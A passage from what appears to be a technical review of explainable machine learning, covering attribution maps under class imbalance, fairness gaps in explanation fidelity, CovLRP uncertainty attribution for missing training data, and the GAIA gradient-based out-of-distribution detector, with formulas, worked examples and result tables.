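| Narrow eyes | 11.6 | 67.9 / 2.1 | 52.2 / 2.3 | 25.2 / 17.2 | 51.4 / 66.6 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5 | 1.8 / 0.2 | 71.0 / 0.1 | 1.3 / 0.7 | 77.0 / 57.1 |
| Bald | 2.3 | 19.1 / 0.5 | 74.4 / 0.1 | 2.5 / 3.2 | 68.7 / 43.1 |

On all 34 attributes with a split more uneven than 40 to 60, the unbalanced network's maps had more heat in the expected region for the rarer answer than for the common one, even though the network saw far more examples of the common one. This was also true of "Young", where "yes" is the common answer, so the pattern follows rarity and not the word "yes". For many common answers, the average map was empty or had its heat in a corner of the photograph. Rebalancing moved much of the heat to the face and evened out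 the errors, but it led to more mistakes on the common answers.

### A rule with one side

The training target explains most of this. AFFACT learned to output +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", with a penalty equal to the squared error. The best constant output for "bald" is the average target,

$$0.023 \times 1 + 0.977 \times (-1) = -0.954.$$

A network that outputs −0.954 for every face is within 0.05 of the target, −1, on faces with hair. Only the bald faces leave large errors, so the network mainly has to learn signs of baldness. It can answer "not bald" using the bias, a constant that the last layer adds for every picture. The balanced version gives each bald face about 42 times the weight of a face with hair ($0.977/0.023$). The best constant output is then 0, so the network has to find evidence for both answers.

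Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the unbalanced network bases its common answers on dubious features seems too harsh as a general verdict. A sensible person also answers "no glasses" because they see no glasses, and the network made very few mistakes on this attribute. On "narrow eyes" it missed two thirds of the positive cases, although the contrast between the maps was almost the same. The contrast therefore shows that the rule is one-sided, but we need the error rates to tell whether it works. A one-sided rule could still fail on unusual inputs. If the "no" comes from the bias, the network will probably also give it when a hand covers the eyes.

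The maps are also a poor way to count missing examples. "Straight hair" and "brown hair" are almost equally rare (20.9% and 20.4%) and share an expected region, but the heat in that region for "no" was 31.1% for straight hair and 11.2% for brown hair. The label frequencies give the imbalance exactly and are easy to compute.

The measured share of heat in the region also depends on the attribution method. For "not bald" in the unbalanced network, it was 0.1% with Grad-CAM and 14.1% with HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell's activation by its own gradient instead of an average gradient. The share was still far higher for "bald" with both methods, at 74.4% with Grad-CAM and 78.4% with HiResCAM. For "attractive", it was 95.1% with Grad-CAM but only 6.3% with Grad-CAM++, another variant.

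### When the rare thing has no label

A frequency table covers only what someone thought to label. If the "eyeglasses" pictures included a few monocles, the table would not show them. The maps might, if the network recognised monocle wearers by their hats, because the heat would then lie outside the eye region. An analyst could sort the "eyeglasses" pictures by $E$ and look at the lowest ones, or cluster the maps as SpRAy does. Some odd maps would have other causes, such as wrong labels, and Zhang and colleagues found a few empty maps that they could not explain, even in the balanced network.

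Maps can also help identify which existing labels to compare. For faces without earrings, the heat spread over much of the face, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network was using gender, which correlates with earrings. CelebA has a gender label, so a cross-table of gender and earrings could check whether that correlation is in the data. The map helps narrow the search to this pair from the 780 that CelebA's 40 labels form.

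Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable ML for Imbalanced Data*, offer a set of tools for finding such unlabelled structure, and most of them do not use attribution. They take the numbers that a convolutional network passes to its final layer, called feature embeddings, and compare images by those. This sorts each class into four kinds of example, from which they draw representative pictures, or prototypes:

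- **Safe** examples lie among others of their own class.
- **Border** examples lie near the boundary with another class.
- **Rare** examples belong to a small sub-concept within the class.
- **Outliers** stand apart and may be noise.

The embeddings also show which classes overlap. Dablain and colleagues report that they can use this overlap to predict, from training data alone, which classes will produce the most false positives for a given class. This is useful when a class has too few images to set any aside for validation.

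The tool uses attribution only at the end, to summarise the colours a network relies on. For each image, it uses the gradient to find the pixels that most influence the decision, then adds up their colours across the class. For aeroplanes, the result might be blue. The summary lets a reader take in thousands of images at a glance, but it discards position, so it could not have distinguished real sky from the blue padding that Lapuschkin and colleagues found.

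The sorting can fail for rare groups because it relies on features that the network learned from the same imbalanced data. If a network never learned to tell foals from adult horses, the few foals will lie among the adults, and the tool will label them safe.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Comparing maps between groups assumes that the maps describe the model equally well for each group. Two studies from 2022 tested this assumption on tabular data about people. They call an explanation's agreement with the model its fidelity.

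One method in both studies was LIME. It makes many slightly altered copies of a table row, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the answers:

$$\arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $L$ measures how far $g$ departs from the real model $f$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original row $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity mainly as the share of people for whom the simple model gives the same answer as the real one. If $F$ is this share for everyone and $F_j$ the share for group $j$, the two fidelity gaps are

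$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \text{average of } |F_j - F_k| \text{ over all pairs of groups}.$$

The first compares the worst-explained group with the overall average, and the second compares the groups with each other. The table shows both, in percentage points, for LIME explanations of a logistic regression and a neural network.

| Dataset and prediction | People | Groups | Logistic regression: $\Delta$ / $\Delta^{\text{group}}$ | Neural network: $\Delta$ / $\Delta^{\text{group}}$ |
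|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: earns over $50,000 | 48,842 | sex (2) | 0.8 / 2.4 | 6.9 / 20.6 |
| LSAC: passes the bar exam | 20,427 | race (5) | 2.0 / 1.5 | 21.4 / 12.2 |
| MIMIC: dies in intensive care | 21,139 | sex (2) | 0.4 / 1.1 | 0.8 / 1.4 |
| Recidivism: reoffends | 6,150 | race (2) | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 2.4 |

The large gaps occur with neural networks on two of the four datasets, and they don't always disadvantage the smaller group. With two groups, $\Delta$ equals $\Delta^{\text{group}}$ times the share of the better-explained group. For the neural network on Adult, $6.9/20.6$ is about one third, so the worse-explained group, men, makes up about two thirds of the data. Balagopalan and colleagues also note that the worst-explained group is not always the minority, and they still found gaps after training the models on equal numbers from each group.

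SHAP, a widely used method for computing Shapley values, showed no gap when it used every feature. Completeness guarantees this because the contributions add up to the model's score, and so reproduce its answer, whether or not they divide the credit sensibly. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

A fidelity gap can mislead someone who uses the simple model to check the real one for bias. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the simple model's estimate of the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions is off by the difference between the groups' average signed errors. If the simple model's rate of positive predictions is 2 points too high for men and 1 point too low for women, it overstates men's rate relative to women's by 3 points.

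*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) used a fidelity measure on which an explanation can score poorly even if it satisfies completeness. The researchers kept the five features that an explanation ranked highest, added small random changes to the others, and recorded how much the prediction moved. If it moved a lot, the explanation had missed something important. They applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to two models on each of three datasets about credit, school performance and reoffending. Fidelity differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons, 7 of them with neural networks.

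Across all measures of explanation quality, 30 of 162 comparisons were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 8. This is decent evidence that some gaps exist, but weaker evidence for any particular one. Each comparison used five runs per group, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.008, which is too large to remain significant after a strict correction for 162 tests. The measure can also be high because a group's predictions are sensitive to small changes, even if the explanation ranks the features correctly.

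More recent work extends these comparisons to text and medical images. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he". The dataset has 1,610 sentences for each gender, so unequal numbers in it cannot explain a gap between genders. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) compared attribution maps for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, across five demographic groups. The maps varied much less between groups than the classifier's performance did. But the comparison included only correctly classified images, so it could not show how the maps behave when the classifier is wrong. Maps that are similar across groups can also be equally unfaithful to the classifier.

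*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) sets out a stricter test for mammography, where dense tissue makes tumours harder to see. The test scores maps against outlines of the lesions and corrects for chance, since even a random map places more attribution in a larger region. It also checks separately whether the map marks the pixels the classifier uses and whether the classifier relies on the lesion. The face study could not separate these questions because its measure $E$ depends on both.

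### Is a poor fit a sign of thin data?

If scarce data made explanations less faithful, less faithful explanations for a group could reveal that the data contain too few examples of it. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) write that minorities receive less faithful explanations because their examples are sparse, and cite *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) as having found this among patients. But the 2020 paper introduces a way to divide a model's accuracy, or its unfairness, among the features, and illustrates it with features such as sex and marital status. Dai and colleagues likewise describe the method as a tool for explaining unfairness. Since this is a different subject from how faithful explanations are, the claim needs other evidence.

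Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested possible causes by simulating 20,000 people in two groups and changing one property of the data at a time. The table gives the gap in LIME's fidelity between the two groups, in percentage points, for neural networks with and without group membership as an input.

| Change in the data | Group not an input | Group an input |
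|---|---|---|
| One group's share of the training data falls from 50% to 5% | 0.19 → 0.19 | never above 1.6 |
| Training data cover 20% instead of 100% of one group's range on a feature | 0.18 → 0.84 | 0.18 → 4.46 |
| The relation between features and outcome differs strongly instead of moderately between groups | 3.70 → 27.63 | 1.47 → 5.92 |

The group's share of the training data made little difference. A missing part of the group's range, a data gap in the sense used here, mattered more when the network received group membership as an input. By far the largest gap between the groups came from a concept shift, even though the training data had equal numbers from each. An analyst who took that gap as a sign of too little data would look for more examples, when the network actually lacked the group variable.

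The first row is a weaker test of scarcity than it looks, because even 5% of the 14,000 training rows was 700 people, each described by only two or three numbers. On the real Adult data, reducing the share of men from 50% to 5% widened the gap for logistic regression from 1.40 to 3.77 points in one version and from 1.13 to 2.11 in the other. For the neural networks, the change was less than 1 point. When Mhasawade and colleagues instead removed men with longer working hours from the training data, the gap for one neural network shrank from 2.93 to 0.50 points, whereas a reliable signal of missing data would have grown.

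A model can perform poorly for a group without showing a fidelity gap. If it was trained on so few members of a group that it predicts "no" for all of them, a linear explanation can reproduce that constant prediction perfectly, so fidelity for the group is 100%. When Balagopalan and colleagues removed every feature related to race from the bar-exam data, the models made the same prediction for everyone, and the fidelity gaps fell to zero. In the simulations with concept shift, the gap for logistic regression never exceeded 0.55 points, even as the difference in the model's accuracy between the groups grew.

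Dai and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that unequal stability of explanations "may be a warning sign" of problems with the model. Stability here means that similar people receive similar explanations. A difference between groups is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show that scarce data is the cause. Both measures also require group labels, which can be used to count the members of each group directly.

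## Locating a missing feature by attributing the model's uncertainty

Comparing or clustering the attribution maps of a training set cannot reveal a group that is absent from it, such as people wearing eyeglasses. The first sign of such a gap may come after deployment, when several models that normally agree give different answers for a face with glasses. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for mapping which pixels cause the disagreement.

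The method needs an ensemble, a set of $M$ networks that learned the same task but differ by chance, for example because their weights started from different random values. If network $m$ outputs $y_m$ for an input and the average output is $\bar y$, the uncertainty is the variance

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y_m - \bar y)^2.$$

The formula also works with Monte Carlo dropout, a cheaper substitute that runs one network several times with randomly chosen units switched off.

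### Splitting the variance among the pixels

Let $R_{im}$ be the ordinary attribution of feature $i$ in network $m$, computed with LRP or gradient times input. If each network's attributions add up to its output, then subtracting the averages gives

$$y_m - \bar y = \sum_i (R_{im} - \bar R_i).$$

Squaring the right-hand side produces one product for every pair of features. Averaging these products over the networks turns each of them into a covariance:

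$$s^2 = \sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (R_{im}-\bar R_i)(R_{jm}-\bar R_j) = \sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j).$$

The entries of the covariance matrix therefore add up to the uncertainty, a property that Bley and colleagues call conservation. They derive the same matrix differently, by writing the variance as a weighted sum of products $y_m y_{m'}$ and attributing each product to pairs of features. In practice, one computes an ordinary attribution map for each network and then takes the covariance of the maps. The method is called CovLRP when the maps come from LRP and CovGI when they come from gradient times input.

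Conservation is exact only if the ordinary attributions are complete. Bley and colleagues used a variant of LRP that assigns part of the score to the networks' bias terms, so their maps account for the variance only approximately.

The covariance matrix for a photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 1.6 billion entries, too many to inspect. The simplest summary is the diagonal, which gives the variance of each pixel's attribution. These values are never negative and ignore all interactions between pixels. The marginal summary sums each column of the matrix, which splits every interaction equally between the two pixels.

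Three networks and two features are enough for an example:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Glasses | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Output | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.287 |

The covariance between face and glasses is 0.02 and appears twice in the matrix, so the total is $0.007 + 0.240 + 2 \times 0.02 = 0.287$. The glasses alone account for 0.24 of this, or 84%. But their average attribution is zero, so an ordinary map of the ensemble's mean prediction would show nothing there. Averaging maps is a common way to get a stable picture. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), for example, averages the Grad-CAM maps of nine networks for chest X-rays. That suits a doctor who wants to see the consensus, but it hides the disagreement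 that CovLRP measures.

A linear model shows why a missing feature should cause disagreement. If $y_m = \sum_i w_{im}x_i$, the diagonal entry for feature $i$ is

$$x_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_i).$$

Training changes a weight only through examples in which its feature is present. If the training data contains no glasses, each network's weight for glasses stays at its random starting value, which differs between networks. These weights have no effect until someone wearing glasses appears and $x_i$ stops being zero. The argument applies less cleanly to deep networks, because the edges and dark colours of glasses also occur in eyebrows and hair, so training changes some of the weights that glasses activate. The argument also fails if the developers use weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling all weights towards zero, because the unused weights then shrink in every network and the disagreement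 disappears.

The same formula gives no attribution to a feature that is absent from the input. If every face in the training data had worn glasses, a face without them would be unfamiliar, but the map could not highlight the missing glasses.

The diagonal has two further weaknesses. First, it can be positive even when the uncertainty is zero. If two networks both output 1.5, but one attributes 1.0 to the eyes and 0.5 to the mouth and the other does the reverse, the diagonal entry for each feature is 0.0625. An analyst should therefore check $s^2$ before reading the map. Second, the diagonal depends on how finely one divides the picture. If the glasses in the example covered 100 pixels with equal shares of the attribution, the pixels' variances would add up to only 0.0024 instead of 0.24, because nearly all the variance would be in the covariances between them. With a mask of the glasses,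 one can avoid this by adding up the attributions inside the mask before taking the variance.

### Training without eyeglasses or hats

Bley and colleagues tested CovLRP on classifying CelebA faces as male or female. They removed every image with eyeglasses from the training data, trained an ensemble of five VGG-16 convolutional networks, and then fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the removed images. They repeated the procedure with hats. The test set, CelebA-HQ, contains 30,000 of the CelebA faces and image masks that outline each visual feature, so the researchers could add up the attribution that fell on glasses, hats, hair and other features.

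Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats. From the test images with each feature, Bley and colleagues then took the 100 whose uncertainty had fallen the most and computed their diagonal CovLRP maps before and after fine-tuning. The omitted feature was a primary source of uncertainty in the original ensembles, and its share shrank markedly after fine-tuning. They show the shares in a histogram, without exact figures. The heatmaps they print also show much less heat on the glasses or hat once the networks had seen such images.

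The gain of 0.3 points means that about 90 more faces were classified correctly. If eyeglasses are as common in the test set as in CelebA as a whole (6.5%), about 1,950 test faces have them. The original ensemble made only about 630 errors, so it must have classified most people with glasses correctly. This makes sense because the rest of the face is usually enough to tell men from women. The gap therefore did little damage to accuracy, and some of the improvement may have come from more training. A control ensemble, fine-tuned for equally long on faces without glasses, would have separated the effect of extra training from the effect of adding glasses.

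The choice of the 100 images is a more serious problem. Ranking images by how much fine-tuning reduces their uncertainty requires the fine-tuned ensemble, which can't be trained without the missing images. A developer who doesn't know about the gap has only the original ensemble and would probably start with the most uncertain faces. Some of these would have glasses, but others might be blurred, turned away from the camera or wrongly labelled. The selection also makes the result more likely, because training on faces with glasses should reduce uncertainty most on the faces where glasses had caused it.

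In a fairer test, someone who doesn't know which feature is missing would try to identify it from the maps of the 100 most uncertain faces out of all 30,000. Anyone would notice glasses if they dominated 60 of the maps, but if they dominated only 8, they could easily pass for one oddity among many. We can't tell from the published experiment which result is more likely. It does show that CovLRP attributes the uncertainty to the right object on suitable images, which is necessary for the method to work at all.

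### Removing the features that cause the disagreement

The main quantitative comparison with other explainers used tables of numbers and regression, not photographs and classification. Bley and colleagues trained ensembles on seven datasets, with targets such as house prices, wine quality and bicycle rentals. For the 100 most uncertain test rows in each, they removed the features one at a time, starting with the one that the explanation ranked highest, and recorded the remaining uncertainty. They replaced each removed value with one that was plausible given the remaining columns. A good explanation makes the uncertainty fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. These are the averages over the seven datasets:

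| Explainer | Ensemble of 10 networks | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| CovGI, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| LRP on the variance itself | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient times input | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Input gradient | 0.482 | 0.510 |

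Diagonal CovLRP was best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets with each type of ensemble. With the ensembles of 10 networks, sampled Shapley values beat it on kin8nm, a dataset about a robot arm. With Monte Carlo dropout, diagonal CovGI beat it narrowly on the bicycle rental dataset. Its margin over the closest competitor, LRP applied directly to the variance, is modest, at 0.269 against 0.288. The competitor treats the variance formula as one more layer of the network. It also does slightly better than diagonal CovGI, so the choice of the underlying attribution method matters about as much as the covariance.

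Oddly, the diagonal beats the marginal summary, even though the marginal summary uses more information. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions describe the input only locally and become unreliable as more features are removed. This is plausible, but it would also mean that a summary's benchmark score depends partly on how well it suits the removal procedure.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, raise a related doubt about this kind of benchmark, because removing a feature can push the input away from the training data and create new uncertainty. They ran the covariance method with several underlying explainers on a table of 11 wine measurements and found that the benchmark barely penalised a bad explainer. With sampled Shapley values, the ranking of the features was practically unrelated from one run to the next (a rank correlation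 of 0.005 with Monte Carlo dropout), yet the benchmark score was 1.22, against about 1.12 for the stable methods. The ranking is unstable because the covariance counts the explainer's sampling noise as disagreement between networks. Schiller and colleagues therefore restrict the method to deterministic explainers with completeness, such as LRP and integrated gradients.

They also tested something closer to finding a gap. They set one wine measurement at a time to four standard deviations above its training average and checked whether it rose in the uncertainty ranking. The score was

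$$\frac{\text{old rank} - \text{new rank}}{\text{old rank}},$$

so a rise from tenth place to third counts as 0.7. LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input all averaged between 0.70 and 0.72, which is a good result. Part of it follows from the arithmetic, because in a linear model the attribution grows with $x_i^2$ even if the networks disagree about that weight no more than about the others.

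On handwritten digits, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of small patches, and the altered patches fell in the ranking on average, with scores from −0.14 to −0.44. The score weights falls more heavily than rises, so a negative average doesn't necessarily mean the method failed. A rise from fifth place to first counts as 0.8, while a fall from first to fifth counts as −4. Shuffling 11 ranks at random would give an average of about −0.65, and a lower one with more features. Schiller and colleagues suspect that the way they altered the patches also contributed to the low scores. Most of the evidence that CovLRP highlights an unfamiliar part of a picture therefore still comes from the glasses and hats examples.

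### When all the networks agree

If the three networks in the example had each attributed 0.6 to the glasses, the variance on the glasses would be zero. This could happen if all of them treated dark frames as heavy eyebrows and therefore as evidence for "male". Any woman with dark frames could then be misclassified, and the uncertainty map would show nothing on the frames.

Networks with the same design and training data often rely on the same misleading cues. For example, all the horse detectors in an ensemble trained on PASCAL VOC could treat the copyright tag as evidence of a horse. An uncertainty map could miss the tag because the networks agree on it, but an ordinary attribution map would highlight it. The uncertainty map can instead reveal evidence that the networks treat inconsistently.

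A different objection is that attributions become unreliable when a model is uncertain. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) argues that software should withhold them when epistemic uncertainty (the part that more training data could reduce) is high, and report instead that the model lacks training. In one of its examples, a model classifies a piece of glass mainly by its barium content and refractive index, and the piece is an outlier on these two features. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that attribution maps of leaf photographs changed more under added noise when epistemic uncertainty was high.

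This is a good reason not to trust a single network's map of an unfamiliar face. It counts less against CovLRP, which uses the differences between the maps as its signal. But those differences have to be concentrated on the unfamiliar object. If a pair of glasses changes how the networks treat the whole face, the heat will spread over the face and no longer identify the glasses. And a developer needs to know that the glass fragment's barium content and refractive index lie outside the familiar range, which withholding the explanation would hide.

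Some later methods look for unfamiliar regions without relying on disagreement. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, use a single network that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. The lack of evidence, which they call vacuity, is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k (e_k + 1)}.$$

With two classes and no evidence for either, $u = 1$. With 9 units of evidence for each, $u = 2/20 = 0.1$. Both cases give each class a probability of 50%, but only the first suggests that something is missing from the training data. The second is a conflict, as with an androgynous face, and more data might not resolve it. Jeong and colleagues draw separate maps for the two kinds of uncertainty, using an attribution method that also counts contributions from the bias terms. Ensemble variance does not make this distinction by itself. However, a network can output plenty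 of evidence for an unfamiliar object, so their method does not eliminate confident mistakes.

*Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) compares five ways of locating unfamiliar regions. It starts from a competency score, which estimates the probability that the image resembles the training data and that the classifier is right about it. One method takes the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels. Another hides a segment of the image and has a second network fill it in from the classifier's internal features, on the assumption that a poorly reconstructed segment is unfamiliar. These two methods did best on three datasets, which covered unfamiliar objects, unseen classes and unexplored areas of an environment.

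This test is stricter than the one with the glasses because Pohland and Tomlin marked every pixel that showed something absent from training and could count both misses and false alarms. But they had to know what was absent to mark those pixels. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) uses the reconstruction method in robot navigation, where a robot can avoid an unfamiliar region even if nobody identifies what it is.

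### Gaps that nobody planted

A convincing study would start with an ordinary model, use its uncertainty map to find an unsuspected data gap, and confirm the gap by counting training examples or collecting new ones. None of these studies does all three, but a few come close.

In the nearest example from their work, Bley and colleagues trained ten networks on German electricity prices from 2019 to predict the next day's hourly prices. They then applied CovLRP to three days in February 2020 when a storm produced extremely high wind power. CovLRP attributed much of the uncertainty to renewable production at night and to dips in demand. There were also strong interactions between the two around midnight, which the diagonal alone would not have shown. This suggested that the networks disagreed most when residual demand (demand minus renewable production) was low. Across all of February, uncertainty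 did tend to be higher when residual demand was lower.

Nobody had planted this pattern, and the map led to a specific hypothesis. But the check was weak because it included the three days that had suggested the hypothesis. Bley and colleagues interpret the uncertainty as a sign of volatile prices, since producers sometimes sell below cost to avoid shutting down their plants. The uncertainty could also come from a data gap, if hours with such low residual demand were rare in 2019. Counting those hours would help distinguish the two explanations, but they report no count.

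Later work on tabular data faces the same ambiguity. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the width of a prediction interval among the columns of real datasets. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. A column can widen the interval because the training data cover it poorly or because the outcome is noisy regardless of the column's value. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) isolates epistemic uncertainty and splits it among the classes instead of the features. A developer could use this to decide which class needs more pictures, but not what those pictures should show.

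*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) looks for patterns across many uncertain inputs, which is better for finding a gap than reading maps one at a time. The method separates certain from uncertain inputs, extracts recurring visual patterns from each group, and measures how strongly each pattern affects the uncertainty. In one example, a dog-breed classifier labelled a white wolf a Samoyed. The explanation of the prediction pointed to a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while the explanation of the uncertainty pointed to a wolf's head, fur and legs.

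Roberts and colleagues also tested whether these patterns could separate pictures of new kinds of animal or object, which are worth adding to the training data, from pictures spoiled by blur or other noise. They planted both the new classes and the noise. Their best version averaged 88.4 on a score for keeping spoiled pictures out of the selection, compared with 79.9 for ranking pictures by total uncertainty. Their best version needs someone to look at the patterns and decide which ones are noise, but a simple classifier did this in the experiment.

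In their final experiment, Roberts and colleagues used a language model that predicts occupations from short biographies. They examined the biographies the model had classified as physicians' and report that the patterns behind its uncertainty captured information about gender. They had not removed anyone from the data to produce this effect. But the dataset, called Bias in Bios, was an obvious place to look for gender bias, and uncertainty related to gender does not by itself mean that the training data had too few female or male physicians.

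## Flagging unusual inputs by their attributions

An uncertainty map helps explain a picture that someone already suspects. But a deployed classifier may receive thousands of pictures a day, so it needs a way to pick out the suspicious ones first. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An ensemble can do it, but every picture has to run through several networks. Attributions from a single network might be enough, if they are spread differently over unfamiliar pictures than over familiar ones.

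An attribution-based detector reduces the attributions for an input to one number, $\Delta(x)$, and flags the input if that number exceeds a threshold. It scores each input separately, unlike tests for a shift in a whole batch of data or monitors that follow a car's camera feed. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, then report the share of unusual inputs that also pass, called FPR95, for which lower values are better.

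*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces two such scores for convolutional networks. Both use Grad-CAM's gradients, which measure how the network's score for a class changes with each cell of a filter's activation grid. Neither requires training data or examples of unusual inputs.

### Counting zeros and averaging gradients

GAIA-Z counts zeros. Many cells have a gradient of exactly zero, partly because a ReLU that blocks a negative value also blocks the gradient. Chen and colleagues noticed that unfamiliar pictures produce far fewer zeros, especially in the deeper layers, and named this zero-deflation. For filter $k$ in layer $l$, whose grid $A^{kl}$ has $W \times H$ cells, the abnormality is the share of cells with a nonzero gradient:

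$$\epsilon_{kl} = \frac{1}{WH}\,\left|\left\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{kl}_{ij}} \neq 0\right\}\right|.$$

Here $S_c$ is the raw score of the predicted class. The detector then combines the abnormalities of all filters and layers:

$$\Delta(x) = \sqrt{\sum_l \sum_k \epsilon_{kl}^2}.$$

Suppose a network has two filters, each with a grid of four cells. A photograph of a horse gives nonzero gradients in one of the four cells for the first filter and two of the four for the second, so the score is $\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.56$. A picture of a tractor gives nonzero gradients in four cells and three cells, for a score of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the two images. The size of a nonzero gradient has no effect on the score, so a gradient of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10.

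The case for GAIA-Z rests on experiments, because the theoretical argument for it is thin. Chen and colleagues prove that a feature whose gradient is zero throughout gets zero attribution, and they interpret missing zeros as a sign that the network gives importance to too many features. But the detector checks the gradient at only one point, where it can be zero even for a feature that mattered, because the network's output has flattened out. The proof also doesn't explain why an unfamiliar picture would produce fewer zeros.

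GAIA-A uses the average gradient of each filter, which is the weight that Grad-CAM gives to the filter. On unfamiliar pictures, these averages include more extreme values. The averages for the predicted class alone make a weak detector, so Chen and colleagues changed the calculation in two ways. They replaced the score of the predicted class with the sum of the log-probabilities of all $C$ classes,

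$$S = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c,$$

and they split the gradient into two parts at the last feature map. The inner part, $g^{kl}$, measures how strongly a filter affects that map, and the output part, $g^{\text{last}}$, measures how strongly the map affects $S$. With a bar for the average over all cells, the abnormality is

$$\epsilon_{kl} = \frac{\left|\,\overline{g^{kl}}\,\right|}{\sqrt{\left|\,\overline{g^{\text{last}}}\,\right|}}.$$

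The division helps because unfamiliar pictures tend to have a larger inner part and a smaller output part. If a horse has an inner average of 0.2 and an output average of 4, its abnormality is $0.2/2 = 0.1$. If a tractor has averages of 0.6 and 1, its abnormality is 0.6. The tractor's inner average is 3 times the horse's, but its abnormality is 6 times as large.

The derivative of $S$ with respect to the raw score of class $c$ is $1 - Cp_c$, which suggests why the output part shrinks. If ten classes each have a probability of 0.1, all ten derivatives are zero. If one class has a probability of 0.991 and the others 0.001 each, the derivative is −8.91 for that class and 0.99 for each of the others. The output part therefore tends to be small when the network is undecided, so GAIA-A partly measures ordinary confidence.

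### How much GAIA improved detection

Chen and colleagues tested both scores on networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The unusual inputs came from other image collections, such as those of house numbers, scenes and textures. The table shows the average FPR95 in percent, next to that of the best earlier method in each comparison.

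| Training data and network | Best earlier method | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 26.4 (ASH) | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 37.1 (ODIN) | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 74.5 (ReAct) | 29.1 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 66.1 (KNN) | 38.6 | 36.3 |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 32.2 (ASH) | 52.9 | 37.4 |

The abstract of *GAIA* reports that the method reduces FPR95 "by 23.10% on CIFAR10 and by 45.41% on CIFAR100". These are percentage-point reductions for GAIA-Z with ResNet34, and the relative reductions are 88% and 61%. With the other network, the improvement over the best earlier method is 19 points on CIFAR10 and, using GAIA-A, 30 points on CIFAR100.

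On ImageNet, GAIA-A had an FPR95 of 37.4% (lower is better), 17.3 points below GradNorm, an earlier method that uses gradients of the network's weights. But ASH, which trims the network's activations, did better than GAIA-A, and so did one version of RankFeat, at 36.8%. Chen and colleagues object that ASH needs careful tuning and say that GAIA has no settings to adjust, although someone still has to choose which layers GAIA uses. For ImageNet, they used only the last of the network's four blocks. With all four, FPR95 rises to 42.4% for GAIA-A and from 52.9% to 63.3% for GAIA-Z. On CIFAR-10, however, GAIA-Z did best with all four blocks, so a developer without examples of unusual inputs could not know which choice was right.

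The averages also hide GAIA-Z's poor result on TinyImageNet, which consists of small photographs of everyday objects and animals and so resembles CIFAR more than the other test collections do. With the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z let through only 15% of the house numbers but 87% of the TinyImageNet pictures. The simpler method of flagging pictures whose highest class probability is low would have let through 77% of the TinyImageNet pictures, and GAIA-A let through 53%.

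Chen and colleagues also tested GAIA-A on ImageNet without its two changes, using only the Grad-CAM weights for the predicted class. This version had an FPR95 of 71.0% and an AUROC of 78.1%, compared with 77.0% and 79.3% for the highest class probability. The weights used to draw the usual heatmap were therefore about as informative as the classifier's own confidence. The improvement to an FPR95 of 37.4% came from quantities that are not normally shown in a heatmap.

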